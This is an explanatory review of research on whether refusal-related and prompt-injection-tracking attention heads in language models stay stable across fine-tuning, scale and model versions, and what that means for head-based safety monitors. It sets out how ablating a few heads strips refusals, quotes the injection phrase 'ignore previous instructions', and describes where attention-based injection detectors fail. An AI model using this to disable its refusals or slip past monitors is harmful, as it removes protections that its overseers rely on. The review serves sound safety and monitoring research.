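# How stable are safety-relevant attention heads across fine-tuning, scale and model versions?

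## Attention heads and what it means for one to persist

An attention head is a small processing unit inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, and each copies information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Researchers have linked some heads to safety-relevant behaviour. Removing a "safety head" makes a model that normally refuses harmful requests markedly more likely to answer them. An "injection-tracking head" shifts its attention from the user's instruction to a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the model should read but not obey, such as a web page or an email. Some monitors read such heads directly while the model runs.

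Each such finding comes from one model at one point in time. Developers may later fine-tune, compress or retrain that model, or replace it with a larger one, and a monitor that depends on a particular head is useful only while that head keeps the same function. Checking this takes care because "the same head" can mean several things, and after some changes it has no meaning until someone specifies a rule for matching heads.

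### What a head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads followed by an MLP block, a small network that works on one token at a time. Heads and MLP blocks add to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. The heads within a layer work in parallel and independently, so their joint contribution is the sum of their outputs.

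A head multiplies the residual stream at each token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process a given token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the same token and all earlier ones, and each comparison (a dot product) yields a score. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1. The head then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. In symbols, the output at token i is

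Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at token j, A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices.

Queries and keys alone determine A, and so which tokens the head attends to, while W_V and W_O determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and two heads can match on one but differ on the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". "Name mover" heads attend to the names and raise the probability of whichever name they attend to. "Negative name movers" attend to the names in the same way but lower that probability, so attention weights alone don't distinguish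 the two kinds of head.

Some monitors inspect only the attention weights, without using the heads' outputs. The detector in *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) takes a fixed list of injection-tracking heads, sums each head's attention to the user's instruction, and averages the sums across the heads. It flags the input when the average falls below a threshold.

Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, commonly counting from zero. This label gives only the head's position. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, head 9.9 is a name mover and head 10.7 is a negative name mover. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for safety heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all.

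### Ablation, circuits and universality

Researchers learn what a head does by disabling it and seeing what changes, which is called ablation. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant, so they replaced the output with its average over a reference set of texts. Zhou and colleagues disabled the two halves of a head separately. One method shrinks the query or key matrix until the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. The other shrinks the values and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the head attends to the same tokens but its output is close to zero.

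Heads seldom work alone. They usually belong to a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that carries out a given task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described circuits in image-recognition networks made up of features, meaning single neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something recognisable. Wang and colleagues used whole heads as the components and included 26 of them in the circuit for supplying the right name. Most work on head stability also treats whole heads as the components.

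*Zoom In* also stated the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for borders between fine and coarse texture, in several image models, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, but if it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year."

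Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality holds only that models share common principles, which each implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. They trained small networks to combine the elements of finite groups, a family of tasks that includes adding hours on a clock face. Every network learned the same general algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. But several sets of matrices usually work for a given group, and which sets a network used, and how many, varied with the seed (the random starting point of training). This is evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The networks were tiny and handled no language, so the result is best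 read as proof that identical design and data can produce different parts. Even strong universality would not be enough for a monitor, because the same circuits could still be in different layers and head positions in each model.

### Four things "stable" can mean

A claim that a head is stable may be any of these:

- Position: the head at the same layer and number still holds the role.
- Role: some head in the changed model holds the role, perhaps at another position.
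- Removal effect: ablating the head changes the model's behaviour as it did before.
- Monitoring: a detector that reads the head, with its old settings, still works.

A head can persist in one of these senses but not in others. For example, it can keep its role when it moves. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum, so shuffling the heads in a layer, each together with its own four matrices, leaves the function the model computes exactly the same. Li and Shen (2026) use this property in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. After the shuffle, each head keeps its role, and ablating it has the same effect as before, but the address of that role has changed, so a monitor with the old list reads the wrong heads.

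A monitor that reads a head's attention weights can keep giving the same result after the head has stopped affecting the model's output. Setting an injection-tracking head's output matrix to zero, for example, leaves its attention weights unchanged on any given input, because these depend on the queries and keys. A detector like Attention Tracker would get the same reading from the head, even though the head now contributes nothing and ablating it has no effect. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but a milder one is plausible, in which a head attends as before while the model uses its output less.

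Heads can also keep much the same ranking while their scores change. *LongGuard* (2026) compared six guardrail models, which screen long texts for unsafe content, with the base models they were fine-tuned from. The ranking of heads by how strongly they picked out an unsafe passage stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.74. However, the median head's selectivity, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.19 to 3.95 times the base model's. These heads find passages in long texts rather than trigger refusals, but an alarm threshold calibrated on such a head in the base model could easily be wrong for the guardrail.

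The effect of removing a head can appear to shrink after fine-tuning or stay nearly the same, depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting rate. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied heads that settle conflicts between a false statement in the prompt and what the model learned in training. These are not safety heads either. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, most of the top heads were the same before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt cut the rate at which the model repeated the false statement by 83 percentage points in the base version but only 34 in the tuned one. Pandere and colleagues attribute this difference to a floor effect, because the tuned model repeated the falsehood on only 37% of prompts before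 suppression, against 87% for the base model, and so its rate had less room to fall. As a proportion of those starting rates, the reduction was more than 90% in both versions.

A head's role can change even if the effect of removing it does not. Ablating a head that recognises harmful requests might let through as many harmful answers as ablating a head that starts the refusal. In that case, training could move a head from one role to the other without changing its ablation score.

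### Which changes preserve the numbering

Five kinds of change come up in practice, and they differ in whether a phrase like "head 10.7, before and after" has a meaning.

| Change | What happens to the model | Does the head's number carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training continues from the existing weights | Yes |
| Quantization | The developer stores the existing weights at lower precision | Yes |
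| New seed | The same design trains again from another random start | No, although every address exists in both models |
| More scale | The model gains layers, heads per layer, or both | No, and some addresses exist in only one model |
| New architecture | The design of the layers or of the heads themselves changes | No, and some heads may have no counterpart |

Fine-tuning and quantization both start from a trained model and keep its heads in the same order, so each head in the new model corresponds to the head at the same position in the original. Heads can be matched the same way between two models with a common base, such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, which are both built on Llama-2-7b. Matched heads may still differ in function, because one head can lose a role that a neighbouring head takes on. But whether a head has kept its function is a well-defined question that an experiment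 can answer.

A head's number does not identify its role across models trained from different seeds. A role is as likely to end up at number 7 as at number 20, and the 32 heads in one Llama-2-7b layer can be reordered in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways without changing what the model computes. Comparing two such models therefore requires a rule for pairing their heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, pair heads by their attention patterns, whereas Li and Shen compare both the QK and the OV circuits. The choice of rule can affect the result, since a rule based on attention alone could pair a name mover with a negative name mover.

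Comparing a model with a larger one also requires a matching rule, because some heads have no counterpart at the same position. GPT-2 small, for example, has no layer 20. Researchers can still ask whether a head with the same role exists, or whether it sits at a similar relative depth, but those are questions about role.

### Measuring overlap between two lists

When head numbering carries over between two versions of a model, researchers usually test whether important heads keep their positions by scoring every head for importance in each version and counting how many appear in both top-ten lists. They commonly summarize the result as the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists.

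If two top-ten lists were drawn at random from a model with 1,024 heads, each head on the first would have a 10 in 1,024 chance of appearing on the second. The lists would share 10 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.1 heads, on average, and roughly nine in ten such pairs would share none. If the lists share eight heads, they contain 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 distinct heads, and their Jaccard overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. This is lower than the 0.8 of each list that is shared, and the overlap does not change in proportion to the number of shared heads. Nine shared heads give 0.82, and five give 0.33. Lists of unequal length cannot reach 1. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), one run selected seven heads and another selected six of the same seven, for an overlap of 6/7, or 0.86.

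Pandere and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B shared eight of ten heads on one of two types of prompt, and calculated the probability of so close a match by chance at about 2 in 10^15. Beating chance is fairly easy, though, because the important heads for a task often cluster in one part of the network. If both lists could only draw on the upper half of a 1,024-head model, random lists of ten would share 0.2 heads on average rather than 0.1. That difference hardly matters when the observed overlap is eight heads, but it matters more when the overlap is one or two.

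The cut-off is a bigger problem. When Jaccard overlap is used to compare top-ten lists, it treats a head that slips from tenth place to eleventh the same as one that falls to last. The result can also depend on the length of the lists. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, Pandere and colleagues measured a head overlap of 0.82 for the top ten and 0.54 for the top twenty, on the same prompts.

For this reason researchers often report a rank correlation beside the overlap, usually Spearman's, which compares the order of all the heads. A value of 1 means the same order in both models, and 0 means no relation. Spearman's correlation needs no cut-off, but it gives every head equal weight, even though most heads matter little for any one task. If the heads ranked 1 to 10 in the 1,024-head model trade places with those ranked 11 to 20, the Jaccard overlap of the top tens drops to zero, while Spearman's correlation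 stays above 0.9999. Pandere and colleagues therefore add a third measure, rank-biased overlap, which covers the whole ranking but gives the top places more weight. Across their three model families, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, while Spearman's correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.91.

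## How heads tied to refusal and to prompt injection are found

Safety heads and injection-tracking heads are found by different methods. Zhou and colleagues (ICLR 2025) disabled a chat model's heads one at a time and measured how much this disrupted its refusals. For Attention Tracker, released in November 2024, Hung and colleagues compared where each head attends on clean and attacked inputs, without disabling any heads, and kept those whose attention shifted most consistently. Each method selects heads using a specific test on a specific set of prompts, so any later claim that a head has "stayed a safety head" depends on the test used.

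### Scoring a head by disabling it

The obvious way to find safety heads is to disable each head in turn, let the model answer a set of harmful requests in full, and count the answers it should have refused. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues put the cost at about 850 hours on one high-end GPU. Their own score takes about six hours, because it needs no generated text. They named it Ships, short for Safety Head ImPortant Score. For a harmful request q and a head h,

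Ships(q, h) = KL( p(q; θ) ‖ p(q; θ without h) )

where θ is the full set of model parameters and p is the model's probability distribution over its response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, weight it by the first probability, and add up the results. Identical distributions give zero.

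Suppose the intact model begins a refusal with probability 0.95 and anything else with probability 0.05. If disabling a head lowers the 0.95 to 0.90, the divergence is about 0.02, while a drop to 0.50 gives a divergence of about 0.49. The real calculation works the same way but covers many possible tokens instead of two outcomes.

The divergence doesn't show whether removing a head made refusal more or less likely. A head whose removal raised the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.999 would score about 0.15, well above the head whose removal lowered it to 0.90. Zhou and colleagues argue that this seldom matters because an aligned model's refusals all look much alike and most heads can be removed with little effect, so a departure from the usual refusal is probably a step towards answering. That assumption is fair for Llama-2-7b-chat, which refused nearly everything in their tests, but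 weaker for Vicuna-7b, which already answered about a quarter of the harmful requests. For both models, they later checked the score by generating answers.

The two kinds of ablation described earlier are called "scaling contribution", which shrinks the head's output, and "undifferentiated attention", which flattens its attention weights. Scaling contribution is almost the same as setting the output to zero. Under undifferentiated attention, the head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a plain average over all the tokens so far. For example, three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and 0 normally get weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Multiplying the scores by 0.001 changes the weights to about 0.334, 0.333 and 0.333.

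For the main test, Zhou and colleagues took harmful requests from three public collections (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct). For each request, they disabled the head with the highest Ships score and let the model write up to 128 tokens. Disabling the head by flattening its attention raised the average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model answered, from 0.04 to 0.64 on Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 on Vicuna-7b. One head holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. These tests used a plain question-and-answer format. With Llama-2's official chat template and system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, but ablation could still raise the rate above 0.3.

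The search picked a head separately for each request, so the figure of 0.64 does not measure the effect of removing one fixed head.

The scoring was also rough. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I cannot" and "illegal", but also "However" and "In fact". A harmful answer containing "However" was counted as safe, which lowers the measured attack success rate. Rambling text with none of the phrases could count as a successful attack, although they screened out repetitive and very short outputs. A jump from 0.04 to 0.64 is probably too large for such errors to explain, but small differences between heads are less reliable.

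### From one request to a whole set

A monitor or a stability test needs heads that matter across many requests, and for this Zhou and colleagues built a second version of Ships. They run a whole set of harmful requests through the model, collect the residual stream at the top layer for each, and stack these vectors into a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its strongest patterns, gives a matrix U whose first few columns capture the main structure in how the model represents the set. They then disable one head, repeat the procedure, and measure how far the new columns have turned away from the old:

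Ships(Q, h) = Σ_r arccos σ_r(U_θ, U_A)

Q is the set of requests, U_θ comes from the intact model and U_A comes from the ablated one. The σ_r are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. Principal angles extend the ordinary angle between two lines to planes and higher-dimensional spaces. Two identical planes have principal angles of 0° and 0°. If one plane is instead tilted by 60° around a line in the other, the angles are 0° and 60°, and the score is 60°, or 1.05 radians.

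This formula gives a head a high score if removing it substantially changes how the model represents harmful requests, regardless of whether the model still refuses them. Linking the score to behaviour again requires generating text afterwards.

To find heads that work together, Zhou and colleagues wrapped the score in a search they call Sahara, the Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm:

1. Start with an empty group.
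2. For each head in the model, disable it together with the current group and compute the score.
3. Add the head that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat until the group has the chosen size, usually no more than five.

This is a greedy search: it takes the best step in each round and never revisits earlier choices. Three rounds on Llama-2-7b-chat need about 3,000 trials, whereas testing every possible group of three heads would need about 178 million. However, the search can miss a pair of heads that matters only when both are removed.

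On Llama-2-7b-chat, flattening the attention of the first head in the group raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.58 on JailbreakBench. The increases peaked at 0.72 and 0.68 with three heads. Larger groups raised the rate slightly less because the model began to produce nonsense, which counts as a failed attack. When Zhou and colleagues disabled all 1,024 heads one at a time, most made no difference and head 2.26 mattered most. Flattening safety heads barely lowered the model's scores on five ordinary reading and reasoning tests, so the loss of refusal was not just a result of general damage to the model. On Vicuna-7b the increases were smaller, at 0.09 to 0.15 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.24 to 0.41 on JailbreakBench, though the two models' top-ten lists of heads overlapped considerably.

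The results depended strongly on the ablation method. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same dataset-level search with scaling contribution instead of flattening, it picked out largely different heads, and the attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat never rose by more than 0.03. They conclude that safety heads matter because they extract the harmful content of a request, which flattening prevents. Another possible explanation is that a flattened head still outputs an uninformative average, and later layers may cope worse with a misleading signal than with a missing one. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. It does show that "ablating a safety head" can mean at least two different experiments, so a test of whether a head has survived fine-tuning should use the same one before and after.

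### Scoring a head by what it writes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, build on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who traced a model's tendency to refuse largely to a single direction in the residual stream. To find this direction, Huang, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average residual stream over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones. They do this at each layer and keep the direction that works best in validation.

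Huang and colleagues use this direction, r, to rank heads, in a method they call Refusal Direction-Guided Safety Head Ablation, or RDSHA. They take the vector O_h that head h writes at the last token of a harmful prompt and measure its length along r:

s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

Suppose r is the two-dimensional vector (3, 4), which has length 5. A head that writes (2, 1) scores 10/5 = 2. A head that writes (4, −3) has a longer output but scores zero, because that output is at right angles to r. A head that writes (−2, −1) scores 2, the same as the first head, because the formula takes the absolute value. The ranking can therefore mix heads that push towards refusal with heads that push against it, much as a ranking by attention alone would mix name movers with negative name movers.

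The ranking shows only that a head's output lines up with refusal. Huang and colleagues then tested it by masking the outputs of the top-ranked heads and using Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify the answers to 50 AdvBench prompts. Masking a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Llama-3 refused to explain how to poison someone's food, but gave step-by-step advice with 50 of its 1,024 heads masked. Masking about 200 heads made the models incoherent. Qwen-7B-Chat showed signs of decline earlier, with 150 heads masked, when 36% of its responses began with an apology for not being sure what the user meant. This looks more like confusion than a return of caution.

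In Llama-2-7B-Chat, heads 12.0, 12.1, 16.0 and 16.30 ranked near the top for all 50 prompts. Most of the high-ranking heads were in the middle and upper layers, whereas the most important head Zhou and colleagues found is in one of the earliest layers.

Part of this difference may arise because the methods pick out different kinds of heads. *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, by Chu, Sun and Weng, distinguishes "detection heads", which respond strongly to harmful prompts, from "refusal heads", which contribute to refusing them. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) makes the same distinction and tests it by intervening on the heads. According to that paper, detection heads attend to the tokens that reveal harmful intent, and refusal heads write refusal-related signals while the model generates its response. Flattening a head's attention should therefore disrupt detection heads most, whereas projecting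 a head's output onto the refusal direction should tend to pick out refusal heads.

The number of heads implicated in refusal varies widely between studies. Zhou and colleagues needed one to three. Huang and colleagues' examples of broken refusals involve 20 to 50, or roughly 2 to 5% of the heads in the model. *First Token Matters* (2026) ranks heads by how much their connections to later heads contribute to refusal, and takes the top 200 in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fifth or more of all the heads. These numbers depend partly on where the researchers chose to cut the ranking. All the searches show that heads differ greatly in importance, but none shows a natural boundary between safety heads and the rest.

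Training also affects how concentrated refusal is in a few heads. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on their own responses to 256 harmful instructions, randomly switching off each head half of the time so that refusal could not depend on any particular head. They also trained on harmless instructions, without switching heads off, to protect the models' general abilities. Afterwards, masking the top-ranked heads raised the rate of harmful answers much more slowly. The models also became much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. Four jailbreak methods had drawn harmful answers from the original models on 38 to 100% of attempts. They succeeded at most 2% of the time on three of the retrained models, and at most 21% on Qwen2. A developer can therefore spread refusal across many more heads with a modest amount of fine-tuning, and the safety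 heads identified beforehand would then account for much less of it.

### Following attention under attack

Hung and colleagues first measured how much each attention head in Llama-3-8B attended to the user's instruction from the last token of the prompt, which most directly shapes the start of the answer. On clean inputs, certain heads attended strongly to the instruction. When the accompanying text contained an injection such as "ignore previous instructions", their attention moved to the injected command. They call this the distraction effect, and it was stronger for kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

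To find the heads that show the effect, they compute each head's attention to the instruction on a set of normal inputs and a set of attacked ones, and keep the head if

(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0

where μ_N and σ_N are the mean and standard deviation on normal inputs, μ_A and σ_A are the same for attacked inputs, and k sets how strict the test is. The normal mean minus k standard deviations has to exceed the attack mean plus k standard deviations. Their default is k = 4.

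For example, a head might give the instruction 0.60 of its attention on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At k = 4, the normal side is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 and the attack side is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The score is the difference, 0.08, so the head stays on the list. If the standard deviation on normal inputs grows to 0.06, the normal side falls to 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, the score becomes −0.04, and the head drops off the list. This happens even though both means are unchanged and the head still gives the instruction two-thirds less attention under attack.

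In effect, the rule selects a head if the gap between the two means is more than k times the sum of the two standard deviations. In the example, the ratio of the gap to that sum falls from 0.40/0.08 = 5 to 0.40/0.11, or about 3.6. A head can therefore drop off the list after fine-tuning only because its attention has become more variable. Comparisons of head lists before and after fine-tuning should also include the means and standard deviations.

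For their small, simple calibration set, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, used "Say" plus a random word as the instruction, and made the attacked versions by appending "Ignore previous instruction and say …" to the same sentences. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, 30 examples give an estimate of the standard deviation that is accurate only to within about 13%. This makes the score of the head in the worked example uncertain by about 0.03, so a head near the threshold could join or leave the list with a different set of 30 sentences.

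Once the list is fixed, detection costs almost nothing extra. Hung and colleagues call the average that the detector compares with its threshold the focus score:

FS = (1/|H|) Σ_h Attn_h(I)

where H is the list and Attn_h(I) is head h's total attention to the instruction I. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the public code computes something else, namely attention to the instruction divided by attention to the instruction and the data together. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction, 0.10 on the data and the rest on other tokens, the published formula gives 0.30 and the code gives 0.75. They also corrected an error that made the code misplace the boundaries between instruction and data for some models. Thresholds and head lists from different versions of the method may not be comparable.

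Hung and colleagues tested five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They reported AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of 2,000 queries in their set-up, the method scored 1.00 on four of the models and 0.99 on Gemma. On a smaller dataset from the company deepset, it scored 0.97 to 0.99. Prompt-Guard, a detector Meta trained for this task, scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on the deepset data.

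They also varied k on Llama-3-8B, using the deepset data. The head counts below follow from the model's total of 1,024.

| Selection | Share of heads kept | Approximate number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 0 | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
| k = 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| k = 2 | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| k = 3 | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

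At the default setting, the detector for Llama-3-8B uses about three heads, so a model update that disturbed one of them would corrupt about a third of the focus score. Relaxing k to 3 brings in about twenty heads with almost no loss of accuracy on this test, and should make the detector less sensitive to the loss of any single head.

These results are more useful as history than as a guide to how well the method works now. The models are small by current standards, and the inputs were short texts with a single instruction. When Kawasaki and Lee reran Attention Tracker on the same five models, they confirmed the average of 0.97 on the deepset data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the tool results an AI agent reads while handling tasks such as banking, the average fell to 0.57, close to chance. They used only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figure is uncertain, but clean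 and attacked inputs had largely overlapping focus scores in Llama-3-8B, the model whose scores they plotted. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) applied the same rule at k = 4 to newer models, keeping 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

Choosing the heads on AgentDojo's own training examples barely helped, raising the average to 0.62. A classifier that Kawasaki and Lee trained on the attention of all the heads, with a separate weight for each, reached 0.94 on the same data. The selection rule was therefore discarding much of the useful information in the attention patterns. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction under attack on AgentDojo, and the rule excludes all of them because it selects only heads whose attention to the instruction falls.

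### Cause and correlation

When Zhou and colleagues disable a head and refusals disappear, that is evidence that refusal depended on the head, at least for those prompts and that kind of ablation. Hung and colleagues only observe attention. The "ablation studies" in their paper vary the detector's settings and never disable a head. Their results show that certain heads change where they attend when an injection is present, but not whether that change causes the model to obey the injection. The change could equally be a result of other components having already determined the model's response.

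Later work gives some reason to distinguish detecting an injection from predicting whether it will succeed. *BASIS* (2026) trains two probes on attention patterns, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether the model will obey it. In Qwen3-8B, the detection probe uses about 10 heads per task, while the obedience probe typically uses 100 to 300. Their weights are nearly unrelated, so the heads used to detect an injection are largely different from those used to predict its success. Gupta and Tembey found that Attention Tracker's score picks out successful attacks better than failed ones, which suggests a closer tie to the model's behaviour. But they note that differences in wording, length or type of attack could produce the same pattern, and they list causal interventions among the tests still to do.

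Attention can also fail to predict behaviour in jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines harmful requests that an attacker has wrapped in extra text. The wrappers drew attention equally whether the model went on to comply or refuse, so a search based on broad attention shifts would not have distinguished the two outcomes. Completely disabling carefully chosen heads still reduced compliance, but partly scaling their outputs or nudging their attention had weak and inconsistent effects.

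Causal experiments on injection exist, but they do not directly test the heads Hung and colleagues identified. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) takes a model that is obeying an injection, replaces its internal state at one layer with the average state from runs in which it resisted, and records how often it then resists. This measures the influence of a whole layer, not of individual heads. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned gates to heads and finds that this makes models more robust to injection. With the gates, most heads shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shift towards it and appear to help the model recognise the injection. Pulling every head back to the user's instruction might therefore remove part of the model's defence.

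A detector can work well with heads that only correlate with injections, but a developer has to recheck them differently from refusal heads when the model changes. If a safety head supports refusal, the developer can repeat the ablation on the new version and see whether refusals still drop sharply. Injection-tracking heads have no established effect on behaviour to test, and their attention may stop responding to injections even if the model resists them as well as before. The developer therefore has to measure the heads' attention again, on clean and attacked inputs like those the new version will receive.

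## Three views on whether these heads persist

Researchers who compare heads across models hold three views on whether the heads persist. On the same-heads view, pre-training (the first stage of training, on general text) builds the important heads, and later training mostly changes how strongly they act. On the same-function view, models keep or relearn a computation, but the heads that carry it out change. On the measurement view, much of the apparent localization comes from the search method, the prompts or the choice of a single model to study. For each view, only part of the evidence comes from safety heads.

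### The same heads at a different strength

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention's effect on safety is "primarily derived from the pre-training phase." They found that the top safety heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b overlapped under both of their ablation methods, and inferred that the shared base model had already shaped those heads. They also replaced an aligned model's attention weights with the base model's, leaving its other weights unchanged. The hybrid was almost as safe as the aligned model, even though ablating a single safety head seriously damages safety. Refusal therefore depended on the heads but very little on the changes that alignment training had made to them.

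The idea that heads persist through fine-tuning is older than the work on safety heads. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. They found largely the same heads doing this in three fine-tuned versions, and concluded that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" the mechanism. This is also plausible because fine-tuning starts from a circuit that already works, and adjusting a head probably takes less training than building a replacement.

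Pandere and colleagues state most strongly the view that these heads persist. They ask whether instruction tuning "gates" a circuit, so that the same heads matter but with different weight, or "rewires" it, so that a largely new set of heads becomes critical. They conclude that it gates the heads that settle conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. They expect tools calibrated on base models, including probes and methods for steering or pruning heads, to "transfer directly to their deployed instruct siblings." If they are right, safety findings from openly released base models could also apply to the products people use. They studied only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and leave larger ones as an open question.

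A change in the strength of these heads can still greatly affect behaviour. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a case in which fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices, made refusal heads less active but changed the other heads little. A model altered in this way could refuse much less often even if a search still found the same heads in the same places.

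For monitors, the view rests on the assumption that a model's successor represents harmfulness in nearly the same way, so a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads internal activations) trained on the base model still separates harmful from harmless requests. Tsatsos (2026) calls this the preserved-representation assumption in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The representation can shift somewhat without affecting the probe, which measures how far an activation lies along one direction and gives the same score after movement at right angles to it. Tsatsos found that the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so even the largest turn would, by itself, leave a probe aligned with the old direction about four-fifths of the separation. The probes ranked prompts about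 as well as before, but they read the residual stream rather than individual heads.

Supporters of the same-heads view can accept two limits on it. It applies only to models that share a base, because a model trained from another seed inherits no heads. Post-training may also create new mechanisms. Tsatsos cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which some training methods produced a distinct refusal mechanism.

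### The same function in different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks several circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. Some heads stopped performing their function and others began performing it, but the algorithm for supplying the right name in a sentence stayed much the same. Models of different sizes also used similar algorithms. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in a small model can be informative about larger models and models trained for longer.

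These handovers happened within single training runs, so they were real changes of role rather than the arbitrary renumbering of heads that comes with a new seed. If continued pre-training can move a role between heads, long enough fine-tuning might too. But Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms than the simple tasks they tested. Refusing harmful requests could be one of those harder tasks.

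Other researchers see more stability in what models represent than in the algorithms that produce those representations. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar across seeds than the heads that write to it. They suggest that the training objective and the shared residual pathway may push separately trained models towards similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models converge on a common geometry as they become more capable, so the same examples lie close together or far apart in each model.

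Two models can share a geometry but use different coordinates, just as two maps of a city can agree on every distance when one has north at the top and the other has east. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, address this by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples. Probes trained on those angles in one model kept most of their accuracy in other models, without any labelled data from them. But transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model detected the property well.

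Evidence that models converge on similar representations doesn't show that they converge on similar circuits. Two models could use quite different heads to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and still arrange those requests in the same way in the residual stream.

### A product of the method or the model

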